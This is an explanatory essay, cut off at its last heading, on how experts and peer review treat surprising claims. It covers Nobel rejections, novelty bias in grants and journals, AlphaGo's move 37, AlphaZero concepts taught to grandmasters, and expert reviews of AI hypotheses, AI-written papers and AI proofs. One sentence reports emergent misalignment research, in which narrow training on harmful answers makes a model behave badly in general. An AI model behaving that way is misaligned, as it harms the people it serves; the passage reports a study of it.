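For *Rejecting and resisting Nobel class discoveries* (2009), the physicist Juan Miguel Campanario searched laureates' autobiographies, Nobel lectures and other first-hand accounts for stories of resistance. He reported 19 future laureates whose discoveries met resistance from other scientists and 24 whose discoveries met it from journal editors or referees.

In some of these cases the referees thought the claim was false. When David Lee, Douglas Osheroff and Robert Richardson reported that helium-3 becomes a superfluid, a liquid that flows without friction, a referee wrote that the system "cannot do what the authors are suggesting it does". The three physicists eventually persuaded the editor. All three referees of a paper by Thomas Cech objected when he called RNA a catalyst, because biochemists believed that only proteins could be enzymes. In 1980 the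 NIH turned down Mario Capecchi's plan to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells because reviewers thought the new DNA had almost no chance of finding its matching sequence. He went ahead anyway, and the same panel began its review of his 1984 application with "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice."

When Baruch Blumberg linked a virus to hepatitis, his referees objected that there were already many candidate viruses. That was a sensible reason to doubt any new candidate, but his was the right one.

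Other rejections had little to do with whether the work was correct. *Nature* declined Hans Krebs's first report of the citric acid cycle, a central step in how cells get energy, because it already had enough letters to fill seven or eight weeks. The *Journal of Chemical Physics* twice rejected Richard Ernst's work as not original enough. Campanario also considers some rejections justified. A referee found mistakes in Robert Laughlin's first theory of the fractional quantum Hall effect, and Macfarlane Burnet collected more data after an editor told him that he had too little.

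Campanario warns that his sample is not systematic and that his results do not apply to laureates in general. He also had only the authors' side of each dispute. More than 500 people had won a science Nobel Prize by 2008, so the 24 laureates are fewer than one in twenty. The true share could be higher, because other laureates may have had papers rejected and never written about it. Since he started from prizewinners, he could not count the wrong claims that the same referees stopped.

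### What happened to rejected manuscripts

Another approach is to follow every manuscript submitted to a journal. Siler, Lee and Bero (2014), in *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, did this for manuscripts submitted in 2003 and 2004 to *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *British Medical Journal* and *The Lancet*. They traced 757 rejected manuscripts that other journals later published, and compared their citations with those of the papers the three journals accepted. They concluded that editors and reviewers generally made good decisions. But the 14 most cited papers had all been rejected, "one of them twice", as Siler put it in a news report quoted in Legally Sociable's *Many top-cited papers initially rejected by good journals* (2014).

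This sounds worse than it is, because journals this selective reject far more papers than they accept. Suppose they had accepted 50 papers to set beside the 757, and had picked them by lottery. The chance that all of the top 14 would come from the rejected pile is

$$\frac{757}{807} \times \frac{756}{806} \times \cdots \times \frac{744}{794} \approx 0.4$$

The editors did about as well as a lottery might have at selecting the very best papers. This is surprising because their choices were clearly better than a lottery's for papers in general.

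The result also concerns editors more than reviewers. Bloom (2014), in *Peer review and gatekeeping*, notes that editors rejected 12 of the 14 papers without sending them to reviewers (desk rejection). Bloom, an editor at the *British Medical Journal*, argues that critics confuse two judgements. Specialists assess whether the work was done properly and supports its conclusions, while editors decide whether it is interesting or important enough for their readers. Her journal looked for papers that would change clinical practice and did not try to predict citations. The editors may therefore have thought most of the 14 papers were correct.

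Rejection may also have improved some of these papers. Williams's *The Benefits of Rejection* describes a large survey, published in *Science*, in which manuscripts resubmitted elsewhere after a rejection drew more citations. Authors may use the referees' criticism to revise a paper, or find a journal whose readers need it more.

Other journals show the same ability to sort papers on average. *The Validity of Peer Review in a General Medicine Journal* (Jackson, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2011) examined a journal that accepted 128 articles and rejected 331. The accepted articles received 1.6 times the citations usual for their subject, compared with about 1.1 times for rejected articles that appeared elsewhere. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* found that rejected manuscripts earned on average 40% as many citations as the median paper in the journal that eventually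 published them.

Research on decisions at *Angewandte Chemie*, a leading chemistry journal, came closest to counting both mistaken acceptances and mistaken rejections. *The Usefulness of Peer Review for Selecting Manuscripts for Publication* (Bornmann and Daniel, 2010) reports that the journal accepted 46% of the 1,899 manuscripts it reviewed in 2000. Other journals published 94% of those it rejected. In earlier work on the journal, Bornmann and Daniel had classed 15% of its decisions as mistaken acceptances, because the paper was cited no more than the average rejected one, and another 15% as mistaken rejections, because the paper was cited at least as much as the average accepted one.

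If the journal rejected 54% of that earlier sample too, about 28% of its rejections were mistaken by this standard. The standard is lenient, since either decision counts as correct for a paper whose citations fall between the two averages. The 28% is far above the roughly 1% in the example of 1,000 unprecedented claims because the base rates differ. Most papers that chemists send to a leading journal are competent extensions of existing work, and many of those it rejects are sound.

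These counts leave out some of the claims that matter most here. At the general medicine journal, 88 of the 331 rejected articles had not appeared anywhere, and unpublished papers are unlikely to collect citations. If one of them made a correct and startling claim, its rejection would not be counted as a mistake.

Citations also accumulate slowly for unusual work. The chemistry and general medicine researchers counted citations over about three years. In *Bias against novelty in science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan found that novel papers are less likely to be among the most cited over short periods. Other fields cite them more than they cite less novel papers, but their own field does not. According to Social Science Space, moderately novel papers have a better than usual chance of becoming highly cited only after nine years or more. A three-year count would make many rejections of such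 papers look correct.

Citations also don't show that a claim is true. Schön's invented results attracted a great deal of attention for two years, and judging by citations up to 2002, *Nature* and *Science* would have seemed right to publish them.

### Novel grant proposals

To find out whether reviewers mark novelty down, researchers need to compare how they treat more and less novel work of the same quality. Kevin Boudreau, Eva Guinan, Karim Lakhani and Christoph Riedl came close to this in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), using a grant competition at an American medical school for research on hormone-related diseases. They randomly assigned 15 of 150 short proposals to each of 142 reviewers, who scored each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10, giving 2,130 scores. Reviewers did not know who had written a proposal or who else was judging it.

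A librarian labelled each proposal with terms from the standard medical index, about 12 on average. Twelve terms make

$$\frac{12 \times 11}{2} = 66$$

possible pairs. The researchers counted how many of a proposal's pairs had never appeared together in any of some 21 million indexed articles, and ranked the proposals by that share. A proposal with 20 new pairs out of 66 would rank as more novel than one with 5.

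Scores rose slightly with novelty among the less novel proposals, then fell sharply for the most novel fifth. On average, the most novel proposal scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel, after adjusting for topic, the applicant's record and features of the proposal such as its number of references. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2012) estimated that a typical increase in novelty lowered a proposal's rank by 4.5 percentile points, or about seven places out of 150.

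This result is less secure than the random assignment might suggest, because the researchers could randomise who judged a proposal but not how novel it was. To adjust for other differences between proposals, they needed information about the applicants, which they had only for those from inside the university. The estimate therefore rests on 689 scores of at most 72 proposals. Without the adjustments, the drop was only 0.25 points, too small to distinguish from no effect. Boudreau and colleagues argue that hidden differences in quality are unlikely to explain the penalty, because adding more controls generally made it larger. A sceptic could answer that an estimate that grows tenfold with adjustment depends heavily on making the right adjustments.

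Boudreau and colleagues also could not tell whether the judges were wrong, since nobody knows how good the proposals were. They admit they cannot rule out that very novel projects fail more often, though they favour the explanation that experts misread ideas outside the knowledge they rely on.

Random assignment does support the finding that judges gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own speciality. The gap was about one point between the most distant judge and the closest. Seniority made no difference, and the researchers found no sign that judges were protecting their own interests. They think close experts see more of a proposal's faults. Morley suspected that rival experts resented his idea about the sea floor, but an expert referee can be harsher than an outsider without resenting the idea.

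Between a third and a half of scientists who lost a funding competition dropped that line of research, according to a 1990 survey that Boudreau and colleagues cite.

### Novel manuscripts at 49 journals

Lakhani was also an author of the main study with contrary evidence, *Is novel research worth doing?* (Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, 2022). It used confidential review files from 49 journals, covering 20,538 manuscripts from *Cell* and *Cell Reports*, which publish life sciences research, and 6,785 from 47 physical science journals. The files include the rejected manuscripts, which most studies of publishing lack.

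The researchers measured novelty from the journals that a manuscript cites. A manuscript citing 20 different journals has 190 pairs of them, some common, such as two chemistry journals, and some rare. The researchers ranked each manuscript's pairs from rarest to most common. Novelty was the rarity of the pair a tenth of the way down the list (the 19th of 190), and conventionality was how common the middle pair was. A manuscript can therefore score high on both if it adds a few unusual combinations to a familiar core.

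The journals accepted 32% of manuscripts. After adjusting for conventionality and other features, the most novel fifth had an acceptance rate 5.9 percentage points higher than the least novel fifth. The most conventional fifth had a rate 19.9 points higher than the least conventional fifth. At *Cell*, however, editors preferred less conventional manuscripts.

Editors favored novel work more than reviewers did. Across the pooled journals, reviewers' recommendations were not strongly linked to novelty, although those at the physical science journals were somewhat more favorable to it. Editors sent novel manuscripts out for review more often than less novel ones, and accepted them more often when reviewers were equally enthusiastic about both. An earlier version, *Is Novel Research Worth Doing?* (Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, 2021), reported that reviewers at the top journal were neutral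 toward novelty and that its editors selected strongly for it. Wadley notes in *Journal editors, reviewers don't show bias against novelty* that reviewers also did not disagree more over novel manuscripts.

The files include only what authors chose to submit. Scientists with a very strange result may send it to a lesser journal or leave it in a drawer, as a student of Shechtman's colleague did with his slide. This could help explain why Wang, Veugelers and Stephan found that highly novel papers appear in journals with impact factors (a measure of average citations) 18% lower than those of the journals that publish comparable papers. They looked only at published work, so they could not tell whether editors at better journals had rejected the papers first. Information Matters' *Higher novelty longer handling process* (2022) describes a study of some 700,000 publications in which more novel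 papers spent longer in review. The delay could come from hostile referees or from careful ones who needed more time.

### What counts as novel

The grant and journal studies conflict less than they appear to, since both found that some novelty helps. Grant reviewers favored moderately novel proposals and marked down only extremely novel ones, while journals were most receptive to manuscripts that combined a few rare pairs of sources with a mostly conventional reference list. In both settings, unfamiliar work fared better when it was tied to something familiar.

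Grant reviewers also judge work at an earlier stage than journal reviewers, before the result exists. A scientist with a surprising finding can persuade doubters with data, which an applicant for a first grant usually cannot do. Teplitskiy and colleagues connect their result to a theory of this kind. Journals also compete to publish striking findings, while a funder gains little credit for backing a strange project that fails.

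Counting new pairs of index terms or rare pairs of journals finds unusual combinations of existing knowledge, so neither measure identifies claims that conflict with what experts accept. A chemistry paper that used a standard method from astronomy could score as highly novel without contradicting anybody. A paper reporting fivefold symmetry in an alloy could score as ordinary because it cited the same metallurgy and crystallography journals as other papers in its field.

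The journal and grant results therefore do not show whether reviewers welcome or penalise claims that contradict accepted beliefs in their field. To find out, researchers would have to read tens of thousands of manuscripts and record which ones make such claims, which would be much more work than counting references.

### After an eminent scientist dies

Counts of rejected papers miss work that was never submitted. The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new truth wins when its opponents die and a new generation grows up familiar with it. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin tested a version of this idea in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019) by comparing the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar fields whose leading scientists were still alive.

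After such a death, the scientist's former collaborators published less in the field, while people who had never worked with the scientist published about 8% more. The newcomers drew on different earlier work, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Most of the newcomers came from outside the field rather than from among the scientist's old rivals.

Few of the dead scientists had been editing journals or sitting on funding panels, so they could seldom have blocked newcomers directly. Outsiders seem instead to have stayed away while a dominant figure was there to defend the established approach. Cahn believed that Pauling's opposition similarly kept American crystallographers out of quasicrystal research.

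The comparison is good evidence that something held newcomers back, because the timing of an early death has little to do with the state of a field. It is weaker evidence of false rejection, because Azoulay and colleagues did not check whether the newcomers' claims contradicted the dead scientist's, or which side was right. An 8% increase also leaves most of the work in a field unaffected. Many of the scientists who rejected continental drift or the bacterial cause of ulcers later changed their minds.

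### Polanyi's defence

In a 1963 article in *Science*, Michael Polanyi defended the discipline that had suppressed his own theory of adsorption.

Polanyi argued that because scientists work jointly and nobody can check everything, they need a shared view of what the world is like to decide which results to build on and which to ignore. Evidence against that view turns up constantly, and most of it comes from mistakes. If scientists stopped to refute each piece, they would get little else done, and if journals printed it all, they would publish so much nonsense that they would become worthless. He accepted that setting evidence aside had sometimes proved disastrous. He thought science protects itself by tolerating some dissent, but scientists have to decide how much at their own risk, and dissenters will face serious hardship. He wanted scientists to admit that they enforce an orthodoxy, but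 he did not ask them to be more tolerant.

The studies of rejected manuscripts give some support to a presumption against unprecedented claims, because journals that reject most submissions publish better work on average. The polywater case supports it too, because a stronger presumption would have saved many laboratories years of work.

A critic can accept that scientists need a shared view and still deny that they may disregard evidence against it. A low prior is a reason to doubt a claim, but not to refuse an inexpensive test that would settle the matter. Scientists who set contrary evidence aside also cannot find out whether their shared view is wrong, or how often their presumption has misled them. If nobody follows up such evidence, nobody can check Polanyi's hope that it will prove false or irrelevant.

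Discipline also improves science only if it separates good claims from bad ones, a point Boudreau and colleagues made about their grant judges in 2012. Some exploration of unusual ideas is worth paying for, and a penalty that falls about equally on all novel proposals is unlikely to produce the right amount. Like the tighter standard in the example of 1,000 claims, such a penalty shuts out more of the correct claims.

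Polanyi could reply that most tests take time or money and that there are always more odd claims than people to test them, so somebody must choose which ones to try and will use the shared view to do it. That is true, and it justifies ignoring a claim whose author offers no easy or decisive test. It does not excuse the Greek authorities, whom Lykoudis asked for a trial with 100 patients, or Levy, who could have put chlorine by the washbasins in Copenhagen.

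Polanyi was also defending a system that his career had survived, since he had other, more acceptable work to show. A scientist who had only the rejected theory might have judged the system's harms differently, but would probably not have been a professor publishing that judgment in *Science*.

### The rate nobody has measured

Researchers know roughly what happens to ordinary rejected manuscripts. Other journals publish most of them (73% in the general medicine study and 94% in the chemistry one), and on average they receive fewer citations than accepted ones. At the chemistry journal, perhaps a quarter of rejected manuscripts did as well as the average accepted one. Researchers have also estimated how novelty, in the sense of unusual combinations, affects scores and acceptance.

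Nobody knows what share of rejected unprecedented claims were correct. Nor does anyone know what share of correct unprecedented claims reviewers reject, or how common correct ones are to begin with. The last of these gaps makes the first hard to fill by calculation. Suppose reviewers reject 40% of correct claims and 95% of wrong ones, as under the looser standard in the earlier example. If $b$ is the base rate, then

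$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{rejected}) = \frac{0.4\,b}{0.4\,b + 0.95\,(1-b)}$$

| Share of submitted claims that are correct | Share of rejected claims that are correct |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.04% |
| 2% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 30% |

The reviewers are equally skilled in every row, but the share of their rejections that are wrong ranges from one in 2,400 to nearly one in three. A critic who thinks peer review stifles discovery and a defender who thinks it mostly stops nonsense may be assuming different base rates.

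A funder could measure how often its reviewers turn away novel work that proves good by funding a random sample of the proposals they rejected. Years later, it would compare the results with those of the projects the reviewers chose. The sample would have to be large, because if only 1% of rejected claims are correct, a hundred of them would yield about one success. Someone would also have to judge whether each claim was right, possibly decades before the field agreed.

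## Experts judging Go moves, chess positions and research ideas from AI

In Go and chess, people can learn whether an unusual idea was sound without waiting decades. A game ends within hours, and programs now play both games better than any person, so researchers can also compare an expert's judgement with a program's. Research ideas can rarely be checked in these ways. A computer can verify some mathematical proofs, but a hypothesis in biology or social science remains unconfirmed until somebody tests it.

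### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company Google DeepMind, played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional who had won 18 world titles. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a black stone on the fifth line from the right edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's stones on the fourth line.

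Players call this a shoulder hit. It presses the opponent's stone towards the edge but lets the opponent take solid territory there. The website *Move 37* explains that experts had long considered this a bad trade on the fifth line because it gives away too much territory.

According to the same website, Michael Redmond, an American professional of the highest rank who was commentating live, thought the move was a mistake. Fan Hui, the European champion, had lost all five of his games against AlphaGo the previous October and had since advised its developers. He called it "not a human move". It puzzled him at first, but after about ten seconds he began to see how it fitted the rest of the position. The website is a personal project, so its quotations are second-hand. But Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016), a log published during the match, also records that AlphaGo's moves in that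 game surprised the expert commentators.

AlphaGo calculated that people would hardly ever play move 37. According to Google DeepMind, the program first learned from thousands of games between experts and then improved by playing against versions of itself. It could therefore estimate separately how likely a human was to choose a move and how likely the move was to win. According to a Barbican Centre exhibit on Google Arts & Culture, the chance of a human choosing move 37 was one in ten thousand.

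That figure measures how unusual the move was, not how good it was. Professionals called Lee's 78th move in the fourth game "God's Touch". One of AlphaGo's researchers told the University of Toronto that AlphaGo had also estimated the chance of that move at one in ten thousand, and that most people considered it the turning point of the only game Lee won. Most moves that experts almost never play are probably bad, so Redmond's first reaction was reasonable.

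Opinion of move 37 changed within hours. Lee resigned when he was a few points behind. The British Go Association's *AlphaGo makes it two in a row!* (2016) quotes him as saying that AlphaGo had played "a near-perfect game", and the American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016) reports that he said he was speechless and had never felt ahead. He later said he had thought AlphaGo was merely a calculating machine until this move convinced him it was creative. Redmond later spoke of a revolution in the understanding of Go.

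AlphaGo's win is weak evidence that the move was good, because AlphaGo won four of the five games and might have won this one without it. The professionals' change of mind is better evidence, since they could follow what the stone did as the game developed. Their early doubt had no effect on play, whereas a referee who thinks a paper is a mistake can keep it out of a journal.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to chess champions

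AlphaZero, a later program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the program's neural network for chess ideas that people do not have, then tested whether four of the world's best grandmasters could learn them.

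They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. The stronger version was 75 rating points ahead, enough to score about 61% against the weaker one. In each position AlphaZero searches through many possible lines of play and settles on the best. Inside the network, every position in a line corresponds to a long list of numbers, $z$. The researchers looked for another list, $v$, with as few non-zero entries as possible, that satisfied

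$$v \cdot z_t^{+} > v \cdot z_t^{-}$$

at every step $t$. Here $z_t^{+}$ comes from the line AlphaZero chose and $z_t^{-}$ from a worse one. The product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. If the chosen line gave (1, 4, 2) and the worse one (1, 1, 2), for example, then $v = (0, 1, 0)$ would score them 4 and 1, because it picks out the only number that differs. The researchers treated each $v$ as a candidate concept, something the good line had more of. They also searched for concepts that the good line avoided.

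Many candidates were useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them twice. They first took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom found the right moves in a concept's positions, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then checked whether they could rebuild each remaining concept more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in grandmasters' games. This eliminated 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

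The grandmasters, all current or former holders of a world championship title, each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. In the first phase, they looked for the best move in each position. In the second, they saw AlphaZero's move and the continuation it predicted. In the third, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. A move counted as correct if AlphaZero had chosen it.

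| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

At first the grandmasters missed AlphaZero's move in three out of four puzzles. The researchers had selected positions that even a slightly weaker AlphaZero got wrong, so grandmasters may not miss its moves as often in ordinary games. AlphaZero is also not perfect, so the grandmasters' moves may sometimes have been just as good.

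The players improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, did the same on 3 and did worse on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (a measure of how far chance could have shifted the average) of 0.12. That error looks too small, because a net gain of 11 puzzles with this mix of results implies a standard error of at least 0.3. Even so, chance alone would seldom produce a gain that large.

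It is less clear what the players learned, because they may simply have discovered that the puzzles had surprising answers and started looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but think top players are less prone to it because they always look for hidden ideas. When the researchers trained the earlier version of AlphaZero, they compared concept puzzles with randomly chosen positions to see how much any training would help, but they made no such comparison for the grandmasters. A second group that studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions would have helped to show whether the players learned the concepts or only came to expect strange moves. The study had four players, and Schut and colleagues call it only a proof of concept.

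### Moves that felt unnatural

In their comments, the players described what they found hard to accept. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, which develops a piece and helps control the centre, as chess teachers recommend. AlphaZero instead moved the bishop two squares further, to g5, provoked Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then brought the bishop back to e3. A few moves later, AlphaZero gave up its queen for a bishop and a knight. Players usually count a queen as nine points and those two pieces together as six, so the trade breaks a basic rule. But the pawn on h6 had exposed Black's king, which left White better off. Without that pawn move, the sacrifice would have lost the game.

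In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero's plan was to push and give up a pawn in front of its own king. The grandmaster could explain in detail why the preparatory queen move was useful, but called the plan "not natural". Elsewhere, players called AlphaZero's ideas "clever" and "something new", and one called a solution a "very nice idea which is hard to spot". An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), also describes a player who did not learn one concept and rejected AlphaZero's move.

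Schut and colleagues suggest that people learn which ideas usually matter in which kinds of position and look for those first, whereas AlphaZero has no such habits from human teaching. If this conjecture is right, people rely on experience in chess much as crystallographers do when they read sharp diffraction spots as a sign of a repeating structure. Such experience is useful nearly all the time but misleading in the exceptions.

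The grandmasters mostly treated a strange move as an idea they had missed, while Redmond had first taken one for an error. The grandmasters were probably more inclined to expect such a move to be good, since chess programs have been stronger than people for decades. They could trust AlphaZero because of its record, even when they did not fully understand its plan.

### Scientists rating AI hypotheses

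No AI system has a comparable record in proposing scientific hypotheses, and most hypotheses take longer than an afternoon to settle. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to judge AI ideas about questions the scientists had studied themselves. The researchers collected 121,640 papers posted online after 2023, mostly in biology and medicine, and used an AI model to extract each paper's question, background and hypotheses. They removed background that gave away the papers' hypotheses, then had 26 language models propose hypotheses from the questions and the remaining background.

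Each author received five AI-generated hypotheses for one of their own papers. They were asked to score each hypothesis from 1 to 9 on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and their willingness to adopt it. After discarding careless answers, the researchers had 25,139 sets of scores from 6,749 scientists. Most authors did not take part, but those who did resembled the others in field and every other characteristic the researchers could observe.

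Scientists cared most about whether an idea was likely to be true. In a statistical model of their willingness to adopt an idea, probability had a weight of 0.31, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. Biologists and medical researchers put more weight on probability than social scientists did. Bao and colleagues think the cost of failed experiments makes life scientists cautious.

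Scientists also preferred ideas like their own. The researchers measured how similar in meaning each AI hypothesis was to the scientist's own, on a scale where 1 is identical. They estimated that if one AI hypothesis scored 0.2 higher than another, the scientist would rate it about 0.7 points more probable but 0.6 points less novel, and would be more willing to adopt it.

Part of this preference is sensible. The authors had already done the research, so if their own hypothesis had held up, a similar one was more likely to be true. But they were more willing to adopt similar ideas even after the researchers allowed for the authors' scores on probability, novelty and feasibility, so some of the preference had nothing to do with how good the authors thought the idea was.

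Scientists with more citations were less willing to adopt AI ideas, although they did not rate the ideas' quality lower. Senior social scientists were the most reluctant. Their reluctance had some basis, because scientists rated AI ideas in social science as less novel, less feasible and less probable than those in other fields. In the grant competition that Boudreau and colleagues studied, senior and junior judges did not score proposals differently.

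Most of these hypotheses were not unprecedented. The models worked from the background of existing papers, and the simpler models proposed largely the same ideas. All 26 models were less likely than the human authors to propose a null hypothesis, which says that two things are unrelated or that a treatment has no effect. Claims that contradict an accepted link often take this form. The study is therefore better evidence of how scientists treat modestly new ideas from AI than of how they would treat an AI claim as radical as continental drift.

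### How far experts agree

Each author judged hypotheses written for their own paper, so the study was not designed to show whether two scientists would agree about the same AI idea. Bao and colleagues measured agreement about human work, using reviewers' scores for 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. When two reviewers compared the same pair of papers, they preferred the same one 61% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

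A simple model shows how little agreement that is. Suppose one paper in each pair really is better, and each reviewer independently picks it with probability $p$. Two reviewers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.61, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad p \approx 0.73$$

Under these assumptions, a reviewer picks the better paper about three times in four. If reviewers share prejudices, the real figure is lower, because they will sometimes agree on the wrong paper.

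NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has tested its reviewing by giving the same papers to two committees. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. These figures are consistent if each committee accepts about a quarter of the papers and they agree on only half of those. Each then accepts an eighth that the other rejects, and the two eighths make up the quarter on which they disagree.

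Ordinary conference reviewing is a poor test of AI research. Reviewers have accepted some AI-written papers, including one of three generated by the AI Scientist-v2 system and submitted to a 2025 workshop. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can generate papers cheaply, submit many of them and report only the successes.

### AI-written studies and the authors who rejected them

Kirgis and colleagues instead gave AI agents the central questions of two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, reviewed the results. One question was how to control the personas that a language model adopts. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data.

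For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in model credit, and computing power for its experiments. Beforehand, the project's leaders surveyed twelve collaborators, whose median estimate was a 30% chance that a finished paper would earn a weak acceptance or better. The original authors rejected both papers.

| | Personas paper | Detector paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
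| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who reviewed the personas paper, called its experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". He thought the agent had chosen its methods after seeing the results. The five traits it studied seemed hand-picked, and one of its measures looked circular.

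Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, who reviewed the detector paper, called its inference "a huge leap". The agent had tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no internal signal could. Jeffreys had made the same kind of leap when he showed that two forces were too weak to move continents and concluded that nothing could move them.

Both reviewers also complained that the writing obscured the important points, even though the team had already made the agents rewrite their papers to be more readable. Heegner's case shows that difficulty is a poor reason to reject an argument, but the reviewers' other objections would apply even if the writing were clear, and other specialists can check them. Kirgis and colleagues released the expert reviews, as well as the agent's work for the paper that has since become public. Automated reviewers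 had raised many of the same objections while the agents were still working, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

The reviewers had reasons to be biased, since they knew that an AI had written the papers and they had their own answers to the questions. Bao and colleagues' results suggest that such judges would favour work like their own. But both reviewers found the agents' early hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own first ideas, and objected to what the agents did next. They praised the literature reviews and found a few minor results interesting. One of these concerned emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers makes it behave badly in general. The agent found that training on only the style of such answers did not have this effect.

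Kirgis and colleagues state that some of the project's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at runaway speed, which could have influenced the design or the interpretation. Two papers are too few to say how often agents fail. The team repeated the detector question with an agent running another company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it too ran experiments too small to support its conclusions and produced no new contribution.

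These rejections look correct. The agents' conclusions did not follow from their evidence, and the reviewers could say exactly where the argument failed. The experiment cannot show how the same reviewers would treat a sound AI paper with a conclusion they thought impossible, because neither agent wrote one.

### What became of the low-rated ideas

None of these studies checked whether any AI research ideas that experts had rated low proved correct. Bao and colleagues collected opinions about which hypotheses were probably true but did not test the hypotheses. Schut and colleagues came closest, because they could compare each grandmaster's move with AlphaZero's. They showed that the best human players often overlook a stronger player's ideas, which is different from considering those ideas and rejecting them.

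Bao and colleagues' scores could be the starting point for a proper test, similar to funding a random sample of rejected grant proposals. Scientists in the study have already rated how likely each hypothesis is to be true, so researchers could pick some of the low-rated ones at random, run the experiments, and count how many the results support.

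## AI proofs that mathematicians judge without fully understanding them, 2026

A mathematician can check an AI's proof by reading it, while a biologist who doubts an AI's hypothesis may wait years for an experiment. In 2026 AI systems began to produce proofs faster than mathematicians could read them, and a few were too long for anyone to read. Specialists refereed the short proofs much as they would for a journal. For the longest, mathematicians relied on a computer to check the logic and on a few people to confirm that the computer had checked the right claim.

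### First Proof, February

First Proof is a series of tests in which research mathematicians give AI systems problems that the mathematicians have solved but not yet published. Mohammed Abouzaid, Martin Hairer and nine colleagues explained the design in *First Proof* (2026). They wanted to know whether AI systems could answer research questions without an expert's help, and tested only the last stage of research, proving a statement that somebody has already formulated.

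On 5 February, the First Proof team published ten problems with encrypted solutions and gave anyone about a week to try them. The team neither supervised the attempts nor graded the answers. Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, reported that in the team's own trials the models offered a confident proof of every problem, but only two proofs were correct. A nearly identical proof of one of those two already existed.

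OpenAI posted its own answers on 14 February. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that six of the ten had a high chance of being correct, but mathematicians soon pointed to possible gaps in at least one of the six. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* acknowledges that staff sometimes suggested which strategies to retry, passed on feedback from experts, and chose the best of several attempts. Howlett found that several other answers had looked credible until the organisers released their solutions, when experts began to question them. In ordinary research there is no known solution to check against, so a convincing wrong proof can go unnoticed for much longer.

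### The June test

For the next round, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), the organisers ran the AI systems themselves and paid specialists to grade the answers. Each contributor supplied a problem, a complete solution of at most eight pages, and a statement of how novel and difficult it was. Contributors promised not to work for AI companies during the project. They tried their problems on public models that would not store them, and the organisers dropped two problems whose answers followed quickly from published work. Another specialist refereed each human solution.

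Four systems had 24 hours to answer ten problems without human help. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt per problem. The other three were harnesses (programs that call public AI models many times) built by university teams. The organisers labelled the answers with random animal names and gave each to two or three of the 30 specialists who met at Harvard for two days. According to Nature, no earlier test had combined research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

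Referees chose among four verdicts. They chose minor rather than major revisions if they would trust a competent mathematician to fix the error without checking the correction themselves. The organisers also told them never to rate a correct and comprehensible proof below minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations.

| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected |
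|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| All | 5 | 12 | 3 | 19 |

Answers in the first two columns passed. These made up 17 of the 39 answers and covered seven of the ten problems. ProofCouncil gave no answer to one problem because of server errors at OpenAI, whose model it used, and technical faults also disrupted Momus. Pass rates ranged from one in ten for Momus to two in three for ProofCouncil, so a referee who knew only that an AI had written a proof could infer little about whether it was sound.

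### Where the referees hesitated

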